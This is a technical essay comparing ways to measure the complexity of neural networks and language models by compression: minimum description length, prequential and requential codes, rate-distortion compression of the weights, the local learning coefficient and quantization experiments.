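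*Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) measured how well models compressed the same kind of text from different dates. LLaMA and its successor, Llama-2, did about equally well on text from October 2017 to January 2020, which fell within both models' training periods. On text from after LLaMA's training ended, LLaMA's compression became much worse, while that of Llama-2, which had more recent training data, declined only gradually.

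Supporters of the loss view reply that loss should be measured only on new text, where a lookup table is of little help. This largely solves the problem, but Tan and colleagues warn that a newly published document may contain older text, that developers don't always disclose when their training data end, and that a test set becomes less reliable as new models train on it.

Loss on new text measures how well a model predicts documents it has not seen, rather than how well it has compressed its training data. The gap between loss on new text and loss on training text does not measure memorisation alone, because new text also contains names and events that the model could not have learned from the training data, so measuring memorisation takes separate tests.

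Suppose someone attaches a searchable copy of the entire training text to a language model, and the system consults it only when the context exactly matches a long stored passage. The original and extended versions have practically the same loss on new text. On the training text, the extended version's loss falls almost to zero, so by that measure it is by far the better compressor. Neither loss includes the terabytes of extra storage that the copy takes up.

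## The view that the model's own bits must be counted

The second view adds the model's own bits to the loss, so storing a searchable copy of the training text no longer makes a model look like a better compressor.

The idea goes back to *Modeling by Shortest Data Description* (Rissanen, 1978), which proposed choosing the model that gives the shortest description of the data. This choice determines both the model's structure, such as its number of parameters, and the parameters' values. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) credits Rissanen's paper with the name "minimum description length" and with the two-part code.

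The bits for the data are the total log loss. The bits for the model are harder to define, because the same model can have a very long description under one code and a short one under another, as Grünwald notes in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*.

### What one parameter costs

Suppose a sender wants to transmit the string of 10,000 symbols that alternates between 0 and 1 except for 1,000 flips to a receiver. Both know the alternating rule, but only the sender knows how often symbols flip. If both knew the rate of 0.1, encoding the flips would take 4,690 bits. How many more bits does it take to convey the rate?

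Stating the rate very precisely has little benefit. Sending 0.11 instead of 0.1 makes the encoded data about 8 bits longer, but sending 0.101 adds less than 0.1 bits. A 16-bit number would specify the rate to within 0.00002, which is far more precise than necessary.

*Revisiting enumerative two-part crude MDL for Bernoulli and multinomial distributions (Extended version)* (2016) gives a good two-part code for this case. The sender first states the number of flips, which takes 13.3 bits because it can be anything from 0 to 10,000. The sender then identifies the right string among those with exactly 1,000 flips, which takes 4,684 bits. The total is 4,697 bits, so learning the rate adds about 7 bits. This is less than 13.3 because knowing the exact count also rules out every string with a different number of flips.

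For simple models with k parameters and n observations, encoding the parameters takes roughly (k/2) log₂ n bits plus a constant. Each parameter therefore needs one more bit every time the amount of data quadruples.

The file size of a neural network, by contrast, depends on how many weights the network has and hardly at all on what it has learned. At 16 bits per weight, Chinchilla's file is 140 gigabytes, and it would have been just as large before training or after a single batch.

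Quantization rounds weights to fewer digits, so each weight takes fewer bits, but the total still grows in proportion to the number of weights. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network with billions of parameters that has trained on only a few data points. Such a network must have a short description, but typically few of its weights are zero, and there is a limit to how far one can round them.

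The formula for simple models doesn't help either. For a network with a million weights and 50,000 labelled images, it gives 7.8 million bits, whereas listing all the labels without any model would take 166,000 bits if there are ten possible labels. The formula assumes, among other things, that different parameter settings give different predictions, which is not true of neural networks.

### Sending the data instead of the weights

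The prequential code avoids describing the weights at all. It works as follows:

1. The encoder and the decoder generate the same untrained network from a shared random seed.
2. The encoder encodes the first batch of data using this network's probabilities and sends it.
3. The decoder recovers the batch using the same probabilities.
4. Both train their networks on the batch in exactly the same way, so the two networks remain identical.
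5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 with the next batch, and so on until the data run out.

At the end the decoder has both the data and the trained network, although the sender never transmitted the weights. The code length is the sum of the losses on each batch, measured just before the network trains on that batch. On a graph of loss against the number of tokens, this is the area under the curve. Developers who train on each text only once already record this curve, so they need no extra measurements to get the code length.

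In the coin-like case of the flips, the "network" is a single probability. Grünwald and Roos give a suitable rule for updating it:

probability of a flip = (flips so far + ½) / (symbols so far + 1)

The first symbol takes 1 bit because the rule starts with a flip probability of one half. If that symbol is not a flip, the probability falls to one quarter, and another unflipped symbol takes 0.42 bits. After 100 symbols with 10 flips, the estimate is 0.104. The whole string takes about 4,697 bits, again 7 more than if the rate were known, and more than half of the excess comes from the first 100 symbols. The plain frequency of flips would not work as an estimate, because after one unflipped symbol it would be zero, leaving no codeword for a flip.

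Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, showed how much difference this code makes for neural networks. The task was to send image labels to someone who already had the images. The images came from MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs in ten classes).

| Code for the labels | MNIST, kilobits | MNIST test accuracy | CIFAR-10, kilobits | CIFAR-10 test accuracy |
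|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Two-part, 32-bit weights | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Two-part, compressed weights | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Variational | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

The two-part figures count only the weights, so the real totals would be even higher. By these figures, a good image classifier appears to compress very poorly. The prequential code gives the opposite result. On MNIST it needs about 0.07 bits per label, compared with 3.32 for a code without a model.

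The variational code describes each weight by a bell curve instead of an exact number. A weight with a wide curve needs little precision, so it takes few bits. Training with this method directly minimises the description length, but the resulting code was about five times as long as the prequential code on MNIST and twice as long on CIFAR-10. Blier and Ollivier could not say exactly why. Their suggested explanations include imperfect optimisation and the possibility that independent bell curves poorly describe which weights fit the data.

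Each row of the table uses a different network, so the table does not compare codes for one fixed model. It is still a good reason to distrust any claim that a network is complex because one particular code for it is long.

Blier and Ollivier also gave the MNIST images random labels. A network can fit such labels perfectly with ordinary training, but the variational code for them ended up as long as the code without a model. This is the correct result, because random labels contain no pattern that would allow a shorter description.

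The prequential code has a weakness in that large networks can predict very badly when they have seen little data. On CIFAR-10, the best network was encoding new labels in fewer bits than the code without a model after about 1,000 images, but its total code length did not become shorter until 5,000 images. Blier and Ollivier shortened the code further by switching between models as the data accumulated.

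### The model's share of the code

The prequential code gives a description length for the data and the model together. To find the model's complexity alone, people usually subtract the data's part. Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so an untrained network needs 16 bits per token, and trains on five batches of one million tokens each.

| Batch | Bits per token when sent | Bits per token under the final model | Difference |
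|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total, million bits | 40 | 20 | 20 |

The prequential code takes 40 million bits. Someone who already had the final model could encode the same data in 20 million, so the remaining 20 million seem to be the model's share. On the graph, this is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. If training continued for five more batches without improvement, the full code would grow to 60 million bits, but the model's share would stay at 20 million.

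Finzi and colleagues, who use this estimate as a cheap way to measure how much a model can learn from a dataset, derive it from a rule about Kolmogorov complexity:

K(model) = K(data and model) − K(data given model)

This holds up to small terms, but nobody can compute the two complexities on the right. The measured code lengths are only upper bounds on them, and the difference between two upper bounds need not be an upper bound on anything. If a better code could use the final model to describe the data in 15 million bits instead of 20 million, and no code could shorten the 40 million, the model's share would be 25 million bits, which is more than the estimated 20 million. Finzi and colleagues add that even if a program of the estimated length exists, it might take far longer to run than the original training. In any case, no decoder can rebuild the model from those 20 million bits alone.

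Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) support part of the estimate with a proof in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*. They call the difference the prequential regret and prove that, on average, it is at least the description length of the trained weights. The proof assumes that the trained network gives the training labels at least as high a probability as someone would who knew only the inputs, the weights and how training produces weights from data. This assumption can fail if the network fits the labels badly, or if it memorises them so thoroughly that they can be inferred from the weights.

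The condition matters in practice. Of the 99 networks that Yang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100, three fitted their training data so poorly that the regret was negative, which the length of a description cannot be. It is unclear whether language models meet the condition, since much of their loss is irreducible and they never come close to fitting their training text perfectly. Yang and colleagues name large-scale pretraining as a case where the condition could be hard to meet. Their result also measures the weights against the distribution of all the weights that training might have produced, which nobody can write down for a real network.

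### How requential coding works

One could instead try to build a code for the model that leaves out the data from the start. The prequential code is long because it specifies exactly which text the network trained on. Qiu and colleagues split its expected length into the entropy of the data and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true probabilities and the network's. The entropy keeps accumulating even if the network has nothing left to learn. The KL divergence is the extra length due to imperfect prediction.

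However, the decoder doesn't need that exact text to reproduce a useful model, because another text of the same kind would work about as well. Requential coding takes advantage of this with two networks, a student and a teacher. The student is the model that the code describes. The teacher can be any model somewhat better than the student, and in the experiments it is usually a network of the same design trained on real data. The decoder has only the student.

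At each step, the encoder and decoder use a shared random seed to define the same numbered list of candidate batches, all sampled from the student. The encoder compares how probable each candidate is under the teacher and under the student, and accepts one using a rule that gives accepted batches the same distribution as samples from the teacher. It then sends the accepted batch's number in the list to the decoder, which generates that batch from the seed without generating the ones before it. Both sides then train the student on the batch.

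For example, suppose the text is a single letter. The student gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, while the teacher gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. The encoder goes through the student's samples in order, accepts every A, and accepts each B with a probability of one in nine. Among accepted letters, A is then nine times as common as B, which matches the teacher's probabilities. The more the teacher and the student disagree, the further down the list of samples the encoder has to look.

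More efficient selection rules need an index of about KL(teacher, student) bits on average. Roughly speaking, if a batch is 2ᵏ times as probable under the teacher as under the student, the encoder has to look through about 2ᵏ candidates to find one like it, and a number of that size takes k bits to write. In the example, the divergence is

0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 bits

Encoding a particular letter from the teacher with the student's probabilities would take 1 bit, of which 0.47 bits are the entropy of the teacher's choice. Requential coding leaves out that entropy. If the two networks agreed completely, the decoder could take the first candidate.

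The encoder also has to write the index in a form that the decoder can read without knowing the teacher. Qiu and colleagues prove that the expected length, added up over all the steps, is at most

Σ [KL + 2 log₂(1 + KL) + 5.21]

where KL is the divergence for a complete batch. For a single letter the extra terms would ruin the code, since the bound comes to about 7 bits. But for a batch of 500,000 tokens with a divergence of 0.05 bits per token, KL is 25,000 bits and the extra terms add only 34.

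No computer could search the roughly 2^25,000 candidates that a divergence of 25,000 bits would require. Smaller batches shorten the search but lengthen the code. The accepted batches have the same distribution as samples from the teacher, so one can measure the code length without the search by sampling from the teacher directly and adding up the divergences. The theory guarantees that a code of about this length exists. For one run with 100 million parameters, Qiu and colleagues estimate that, with 99% probability, chance would make the actual code exceed the bound by less than 1%.

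The measurement takes about 2.33 times as much computation as ordinary training. Each step includes a training step for the student, another for the teacher, and a pass through the teacher to generate text, which takes a third as much computation as a training step. If saved copies of the teacher from every stage already exist, the total falls to about 1.33 times. These figures count arithmetic operations. Finzi and colleagues found that requential coding typically runs 2 to 10 times slower than the prequential method, because generating text is slow.

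The choice of teacher affects the length of the code. Qiu and colleagues shorten it by averaging the teacher's weights over recent steps, so that the student doesn't have to follow random fluctuations. They also reset the teacher to the student's state from time to time and train it on real data until it recovers its previous loss. After this retraining, the teacher's predictions are usually closer to the student's than they were before the reset. The resets add no bits to the code, but they require more real data and computation than the basic method.

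### How many bits a language model needs

Qiu and colleagues first tested the requential code on transformers with 100 million parameters, each trained on 2 billion tokens. They used three kinds of data: web text split into single characters, web text split into ordinary tokens, and images with one token per pixel. The requential code added 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than the prequential code.

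For a network of this size, storing the weights at 32 bits each takes 3.2 billion bits, and the prequential code was longer than that on all three kinds of data. Quantizing the weights to 4 bits each would reduce their size to 400 million bits. The requential code was shorter than even that, although Qiu and colleagues generously assumed that quantization would not increase the loss. It was also much shorter than the estimate from the area above the final loss. Finzi and colleagues likewise found that this estimate was typically several times as long as the requential code, although the two usually ranked similar datasets in much the same order.

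Compute-optimal language models train on about 20 tokens per parameter to make the best use of a fixed amount of computation. The code for such a model takes about 1 bit per parameter, or 0.05 bits per training token, while the text itself takes several bits per token to encode. So even when the model's own bits are counted, they make up only one or two per cent of the description length.

At the same rate of 1 bit per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla would take up less than 9 gigabytes and would break even with gzip at about 36 gigabytes of text like Wikipedia instead of 580. This is an extrapolation, since the largest model that Qiu and colleagues tested had a billion parameters. But in their experiments the number of bits per parameter fell as compute-optimal models grew, so 1 bit may be too high for a model of Chinchilla's size.

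Their most surprising finding is that larger models can have shorter codes. They trained networks with 1.7 million to 247 million parameters on characters and on images, and networks with up to a billion parameters on ordinary tokens. They then measured the length of each network's code when it reached the final loss of the smallest one. The code became shorter as the networks grew, even though the number of parameters increased about a hundredfold. For the larger networks it fell well below 1 bit per parameter, which quantization cannot achieve because it needs at least one bit for each weight.

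This is because larger networks learn more from each token. They reach a given loss after fewer steps, so the encoder has to send fewer corrections from the teacher. The comparison assumes both networks stop training at the same loss. If the larger network keeps training, its loss keeps falling and its code keeps growing. A fully trained large model has a longer code than a fully trained small one, though code length grows more slowly than the number of parameters.

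Groups of networks show the same effect. Qiu and colleagues trained up to eight networks of 77 million parameters on the same stream of selected text and averaged their predictions. Larger groups needed fewer bits to reach the final loss of a single network. Because all the members learn from one stream, each additional member adds weights and computation but no messages.

This does not necessarily mean that a large network is simpler than a small one with the same loss, because both code lengths are upper bounds and the decoder does more computation for the large network. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the extra computation explains part of the advantage. They also think it plausible that using larger networks to encode the training data of small networks could shorten the small networks' codes. It is safer to conclude that the number of parameters is a poor guide to complexity.

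### What the code leaves out

The requential code reproduces the student exactly, but the student is not the model that trained on real text. Measuring an existing model requires training a student to imitate it, and the code then describes the student. Qiu and colleagues reply that quantization and pruning (the removal of weights) also change the model, so all these methods accept some error in return for a shorter code. They also point out that developers increasingly train language models on the output of other models, in which case the student may be the model of interest.

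This reply is fair for average loss but less reassuring about particular passages. The student is trained only on text that the teacher generates, so it may never learn a rare document that the teacher has memorised but hardly ever produces. The average loss would barely change, but the code would miss something that the original weights contain.

Another objection is that the code doesn't count the bits needed to describe the architecture, the starting weights and the training procedure. Finzi and colleagues leave these bits out as small constants. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) suggests bounding them by the compressed size of the source code together with all the software needed to run it. It recommends counting them when comparing very different methods of learning.

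Networks of the same family need about the same number of bits to describe, so counting those bits hardly affects a comparison between them. Trying 1,000 combinations of settings and keeping the best adds only 10 bits, which are enough to identify the chosen combination. The objection is more serious if the shared starting point already contains information about the data. If both sides start with a network trained on a large amount of text, the code counts only what further training adds. A tokeniser built from text raises the same problem to a lesser degree, and the experiments on single characters avoid it.

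Decoding is also slow. To recover the model, the receiver has to repeat the student's training, which takes about as much computation as ordinary training, and must reproduce every calculation exactly. Two-part codes that store the weights don't require this, so quantization is the better choice for distributing a model. Qiu and colleagues agree, and present their method mainly as a way to measure complexity. Slow decoding is acceptable for that purpose, since Kolmogorov complexity sets no limit on running time. But a short code that needs weeks of computation is not directly comparable to a longer file that is ready to use. Finzi and colleagues therefore set a limit on computation and count the decoder's training towards it.

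Finally, the code never gets shorter during training. If a network learns something early on and later forgets it, the messages it learned from stay in the code. Qiu and colleagues list this as an open problem, because the final weights may hold less information than the code that describes their training.

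## The view that complexity is how far the weights can be squeezed at a fixed loss

In the third view, the complexity of the weights is the number of bits that remain after simplifying them as far as possible without changing the loss by more than a chosen tolerance. This tolerance is the reconstruction error. The measure depends only on the finished network, not on how training produced it. For example, a file might store a trained weight as 0.7318452, but many of those digits are left over from the random starting value and the random order of the training batches. If the network predicts just as well with 0.73, the other digits hold no information about the text.

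### A rate-distortion function for a single network

Shannon's rate-distortion function describes a random source, whereas a trained network is a single object. DeMoss and colleagues therefore use an algorithmic version that Vereshchagin and Vitányi developed, in which Kolmogorov complexity K replaces mutual information. If θ stands for the trained weights and L for the loss on the training data, the complexity at tolerance ε is

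r(ε) = min K(θ′), over all weight settings θ′ with |L(θ) − L(θ′)| < ε

This definition does not include the distance between θ and θ′. Swapping two units of a network together with all their connections changes many weights but leaves the predictions the same, and a small change to one sensitive weight can ruin them. DeMoss and colleagues measure distortion by log loss rather than accuracy because any increase in log loss is the number of extra bits needed to encode the training data with the simplified network.

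Nobody can compute K, so their program searches for a short description and reports its length as an upper bound:

1. Choose two settings, a share τ between 0 and 1 and a rounding step Δ.
2. Split each weight matrix into components of decreasing size (a singular value decomposition), and keep the largest until their sizes add up to the share τ of the total.
3. Round every remaining number to the nearest multiple of Δ.
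4. Measure the loss of the simplified network, and reject the settings if it differs from the original loss by ε or more.
5. Otherwise, compress the simplified weights with bzip2 and record the size.
6. Use the results so far to pick more promising settings (Bayesian optimisation), repeat, and keep the smallest size found.

Their networks include matrices of 128 by 512 weights, each containing 65,536 numbers. One component takes 128 + 512 numbers plus one for its size, so 20 components take 12,820. With more than 102 components, the decomposition would be larger than the matrix, so the program keeps the matrix instead. Rounding then makes many of the numbers equal, and bzip2 can compress the repetition. With a step of 0.05, for instance, everything between 0.725 and 0.775 becomes 0.75.

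### What the arithmetic networks showed

The rise and fall of complexity during grokking comes from this program. DeMoss and colleagues used one-layer transformers for addition and multiplication modulo 113 and two-layer transformers for subtraction and division. The tolerance was 1 in the main runs, but the curves kept their shape at tighter and looser tolerances, so at least this result does not depend on its exact value.

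The measured complexity depends on how well the program compresses. The complete procedure gave sizes 30 to 40 times smaller than naive compression. When DeMoss and colleagues left out the decomposition and only rounded the weights, the sizes about doubled. Without the decomposition, the rise and fall in complexity also disappeared for addition and subtraction in the networks whose only regularisation was weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Even the file size of the raw weights, which barely changed during training, dipped slightly around step 1,000, about when the regularised networks generalised. A flat complexity curve may therefore mean only that the compressor is too weak to detect a change.

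The absolute sizes are less reliable than the trend. Excluding its token tables, a one-layer network of this design has about 200,000 weights, which take up 6.3 million bits at 32 bits each. A fortieth of that is still nearly 160,000 bits. Yet a plain list of the answers to the 2,554 training equations for addition would take only about 17,400 bits, at 6.8 bits per answer. The measured complexity of a network that has found the rule is thus several times the number of bits needed to memorise the answers, which is possible because the measurement is only a loose upper bound.

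The experiments also show why the size of the weights is a poor measure of their complexity. A weight between 0 and 1 with a precision of 1/1,024 can hold 10 bits, and halving its range removes only one of them. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) makes the same objection to standard regularisation, since small weights can still hold information in their later digits. DeMoss and colleagues addressed this by adding noise to the weights during training, which makes details finer than the noise useless. They also penalised matrices that need many components. Networks trained this way had the lowest complexity of all, although the measurement was bound to favour them somewhat because it gives lower values to matrices with few components.

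*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), however, proves that minimising the loss plus a suitably scaled penalty on the size of the weights gives a description length whose ratio to the shortest possible one approaches 1 as tasks become more complex. The theorem assumes that training finds the best possible weights, so the small weights of a real network could still contain unused detail.

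### Letting the description length choose the tolerance

The tolerance need not be arbitrary, because one can choose the value that gives the lowest total description length. In the addition task, raising the loss by 1 adds 1.44 bits per answer if the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual. Over 2,554 training equations, this adds about 3,700 bits to the encoded data. For a network whose weights take 160,000 bits, the looser tolerance reduces the total if it shrinks the weights by more than 2.3%. The simplified network would then losslessly compress the training data into fewer bits than the original, even though it predicts worse.

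The same calculation gives a much stricter tolerance for a language model, because more precision is worth keeping when there is more data to encode. With a trillion training tokens, raising the loss by only 0.01 bits per token adds 10 billion bits to the encoded data. A model with a billion parameters would have to save 10 bits per weight to make up for it.

### The volume of nearly equal weights

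One can also estimate how many bits the weights need without compressing anything. In some neighbourhood of the trained weights, there is a region where the loss is within ε of the minimum. If this region takes up 1/1,024 of the neighbourhood's volume, 10 bits are enough to specify it, since each bit can halve the remaining space. When many changes to a network's weights leave the loss low, the region is larger and takes fewer bits to specify.

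The size of the region depends on ε, so Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, measure how fast it shrinks instead. For small tolerances, and leaving out a logarithmic factor that sometimes appears, the volume follows

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. Each time the tolerance halves, specifying the region takes λ more bits. The next table shows three cases, each with two weights and a minimum at zero.

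| Loss | λ | Volume left when ε falls to 1/16 | Extra bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1/16 | 4 |
| w₁² | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| w₁² × w₂⁴ | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

The first loss is bowl-shaped, so both weights have to be precise. In the second, w₂ has no effect, so only w₁ has to be precise. In the third, each weight can vary freely as long as the other is zero, so even more settings of the weights give a low loss. All three networks have two weights, but their complexities differ by a factor of four.

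Statisticians call a model regular if different parameters always give different predictions and the loss curves upward from the minimum in every direction. A regular model with d parameters always has λ = d/2, so λ can't be used to compare its solutions. Neural networks are not regular, so their λ can be far below d/2 and can differ between solutions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore treats λ as a measure of a network's effective complexity near a particular solution.

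With millions of weights, nobody can measure the volume directly. Lau and colleagues start from the trained weights and continue with a noisy form of training that also pulls the weights back towards where they started. They record the loss at the settings it visits and calculate

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss nearby − loss at the trained weights)

where n is the number of data points and β sets how strongly the process favours low loss. If the loss hardly rises nearby, the estimate is low.

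Lau and colleagues tested the estimates on deep linear networks, a simplified type of network for which the true value is known from theory, and found them accurate for networks of up to 100 million parameters. They also trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with different settings. Higher learning rates (larger training steps), smaller batches and higher momentum all led to lower estimates and better test accuracy, even though the training loss fell to about zero in most runs.

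### From volume to code length

Urdshals and colleagues connect the coefficient to two-part codes. They measure a code by its redundancy, the number of bits it needs beyond those of someone who already knew the true source of the data. Their theorem states that some two-part code has a redundancy of

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a term that stays bounded

where n is the number of data points and m, a positive whole number, comes from the logarithmic factor left out above.

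The leading term comes from a trade-off between the length of the model's name and the length of the encoded data. Sender and receiver share a list of representative models, and those with more volume around them get shorter names. If the sender picks a model within a tolerance ε of the best, its name takes about λ log(1/ε) bits, and the imprecision adds about nε bits to the data. A tolerance much smaller than 1/n lengthens the name without saving much on the data, and a much larger one adds many bits to the data. The best tolerance is therefore about 1/n, which shrinks as the data grow. The extra data bits then stay bounded, and the name takes λ log n bits.

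With a million data points, log₂ n is about 20. A regular model with a million parameters has a λ of 500,000 and a redundancy of about 10 million bits. If a neural network with as many parameters had a λ of 100, its redundancy would be about 2,000 bits.

The amount of data can also determine which of two solutions gives the shorter code. Suppose one solution's λ is higher by 50 but its loss is lower by 0.01 bits per data point. With n data points, this more complex solution needs 50 log₂ n more bits for the model and 0.01n fewer bits for the data, so its code becomes the shorter one at about 82,000 data points. Urdshals and colleagues describe such reversals as phase transitions.

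The theorem assumes that the model can represent the true source exactly and that the data points are independent, which successive tokens are not. Urdshals and colleagues suggest treating each context-length stretch of text as one data point, which is reasonable for the loss in pretraining, though they call the independence assumption a severe weakness for language. The theorem also proves only that a suitable code exists, so it does not imply that rounding the weights or any other practical method comes close to that code.

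### The coefficient as a slope

By the formula for V(ε), each halving of the tolerance adds λ to the number of bits needed. The learning coefficient λ is therefore the slope of a rate-distortion curve with the tolerance on a logarithmic scale. DeMoss and colleagues fitted their curves with the same form, a multiple of log ε plus a constant, although they counted bits in compressed files instead of calculating them from volumes.

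Strictly, λ is the slope as the tolerance approaches zero, and the slope at larger tolerances may differ. A network can be pictured as a collection of mechanisms, each of which takes some bits to store and reduces the error by some factor. A general rule might take 50 bits and halve the error ten times, at 5 bits per halving. A list of exceptions might take 1,000 bits and halve it only twice more, at 500 bits per halving. The best simplified network contains only the rule at loose tolerances, where the curve is shallow, and also needs the list at tight ones, where the curve is a hundred times as steep. In this picture, measuring the slope at every tolerance would separate what the network has generalised from what it has memorised.

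The picture assumes that the mechanisms contribute independently, which may not be true of a language model. It also doesn't describe the order in which the model learns them. The arithmetic networks memorised the training equations long before they learned the rule, although the rule was much more efficient.

A slope also leaves out the constant c, so two networks with the same λ can have regions of very different sizes. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) uses the volume itself, weighted by how likely each setting of the weights is as a random starting point. If a random draw of the weights has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of landing in the region, describing the region takes 1,000 bits. This method gives a number of bits, but it again requires deciding where the region ends.

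### Tests on language models

Urdshals and colleagues tested whether the coefficient agrees with practical compression. They used Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and public checkpoints from throughout training. For each checkpoint, they estimated λ and then rounded the weights to evenly spaced values, using fewer and fewer levels. They recorded the smallest number of levels that kept the increase in loss within 0.5 nats (0.72 bits) per token. That is a large increase for a language model, but they chose it because the loss started to climb steeply around there. Other tolerances gave curves of similar shape.

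Checkpoints with a higher λ needed more levels. Over a large range of checkpoints, the relation was nearly linear and λ accounted for at least 98% of the variation, though the fits excluded checkpoints outside this range. The fits were worse when Urdshals and colleagues set the grid's limits from the largest weight instead of choosing them to minimise the loss.

Other ways of simplifying the weights gave weaker agreement:

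| Method | Relation to the estimated λ |
|---|---|
| Rounding, with optimised grid limits | Close to linear over a range of checkpoints |
| Keeping fewer matrix components | Mostly as expected, but flat late in training for the 6.9-billion-parameter model |
| Noise in proportion to each weight | Mostly as expected |
| Noise of the same size for every weight | No simple pattern |
| Removing attention heads | Curves too irregular to compare |

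The general agreement is encouraging because the two measurements have little in common. But within each model, both λ and the number of levels tend to rise during training, and any two quantities that rise steadily will correlate. Urdshals and colleagues found that plotting the number of levels against the training step gave similar curves. A stricter test would use networks whose complexity falls late in training, such as those that grok.

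The straight line is also not quite what the theory implies. A grid cell with sides of length h has a volume of h^d in d dimensions, and it has to fit inside the region of low loss. From this Urdshals and colleagues derive the number of bits per weight:

bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) × log₂(1/ε)

This makes the number of bits proportional to λ. Their plots show the number of levels, and the number of bits is the logarithm of that number. Over a short range, both quantities can look linear in λ, so the results support the ranking of checkpoints better than they support the formula.

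The estimates are also far too low to be taken literally, since they are in the hundreds even for models with billions of parameters. With a λ of a few hundred, the formula would give the largest model less than a millionth of a bit per weight, while rounding needs at least one bit. The formula leaves out constants that matter at a tolerance as loose as 0.5, but the estimator is probably part of the problem too. The theoretically recommended value of β was too small for stable results, so Urdshals and colleagues set nβ to 30 instead. With that choice, an estimate of 100 means that the loss rose by an average of 3.3 at the weight settings visited, well beyond the tolerance of 0.5. They accept that the estimates depend on such choices and compare them only between checkpoints of the same model.

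### Which error to hold fixed

The limit can also be set on a measure of distortion other than the loss. *Rate Distortion For Model Compression* (2018) defined distortion as the difference between the outputs of the original and the compressed model, and *An Information-Theoretic Justification for Model Pruning* (2021) also chose a distortion that reflects changes in the output. In *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026), Koike-Akino compared several distortion measures on small language models. His program edits the weights, compresses the whole model with Zstandard, an ordinary file compressor, and keeps an edit only if the file gets smaller and the distortion stays within a limit. Without any edits, the 135-million-parameter version of SmolLM2 compresses to 208.5 megabytes. The table gives the savings with Zstandard and with ZipNN, a compressor designed for neural networks,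 on the same edited weights.

| What has to stay the same or nearly so | Saving with Zstandard | Saving with ZipNN |
|---|---|---|
| The function, exactly | 14.4 KB | 0.3 KB |
| The weights | 32.5 KB | −5.0 KB |
| The outputs of each block of layers | 253.7 KB | 261.4 KB |
| The outputs of single layers | 1.43 MB | 1.44 MB |
| The next-token probabilities, light rounding | 12.84 MB | 11.77 MB |
| The next-token probabilities, heavier rounding | 43.41 MB | 39.38 MB |

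The largest saving is more than a thousand times the saving from limiting changes to the weights. The searches differed in which edits they could make and how much error they allowed, as well as in how they measured distortion, so the distortion measure doesn't explain the whole gap. The gap is still good evidence that the distance between weights is the wrong thing to limit.

The last two rows limit the KL divergence between the original and edited models' next-token probabilities, which is stricter than limiting the change in loss. After the lighter rounding, the loss on 8,192 tokens of Wikipedia text rose by only about 0.0005 bits per token, but the model's most likely next token changed in 2.7% of places. Some predictions got better and others worse, so the changes largely cancelled out in the average loss. Limiting the divergence is therefore better for preserving a particular model's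 behaviour. For measuring how much a model holds about its training text, loss seems the better choice, because it does not count arbitrary differences between equally good predictions. Koike-Akino concludes that his experiments do not establish a best measure.

Even a sensible measure can miss damage if it is checked on too narrow a range of text. When Koike-Akino loosened the limit on divergence from 0.008 to 0.01, the file shrank by only another 0.13% of its original size. But on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the increase in perplexity (the exponential of the loss) grew from 0.35% to 3.92%.

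### The same network under different compressors

The first row of the table shows a more basic problem, because the file got smaller although the function did not change. A network's weights can be rewritten in many equivalent ways. Koike-Akino gives the example of two small matrices whose eight entries take six different values. Rescaling the matrices in opposite directions leaves their product unchanged but reduces the entries to ones and twos, which are easier to compress. If complexity is meant to be a property of the function, it should not depend on which equivalent version of the weights training produces.

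In Koike-Akino's experiments, the effect was less than 0.01% of the file. The local learning coefficient, λ, avoids this effect in theory. Lau and colleagues prove that smooth, reversible changes of variables leave λ unchanged.

The choice of compressor can matter more. The edits that limited changes to the weights made the file smaller under Zstandard but larger under ZipNN, so measured complexity would go down with one and up with the other. But for the largest edits, Zstandard, gzip, Brotli and ZipNN all reduced the file by between 20.7% and 22.0%.

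File compressors can agree with each other and still be far from the true complexity. After the largest reduction, SmolLM2-135M still took up almost 10 bits per weight. Quantization to 4 bits would more than halve that, and the requential codes of Qiu and colleagues needed only about 1 bit per parameter for compute-optimal models. These methods allow different errors and Qiu and colleagues used different models, so the figures are not directly comparable. But the gap is too large to attribute to the networks, so sizes are comparable only when the same method produced them.

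### Models that are easy to squeeze for other reasons

A model that has learned little may also be easy to compress. In the extreme case, an untrained network predicts about as badly after rounding as before, so its complexity at any reasonable tolerance is close to zero. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) found a milder version of this in more than 1,500 quantized checkpoints. For Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, the increase in loss from quantization roughly followed

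increase in loss = 0.017 × D^0.525 / (N^0.226 × P^5.50)

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters (without the token tables) and P the number of bits per weight. Doubling the training data raises the damage by 44%. Going from 4 bits to 3 makes it almost five times as large.

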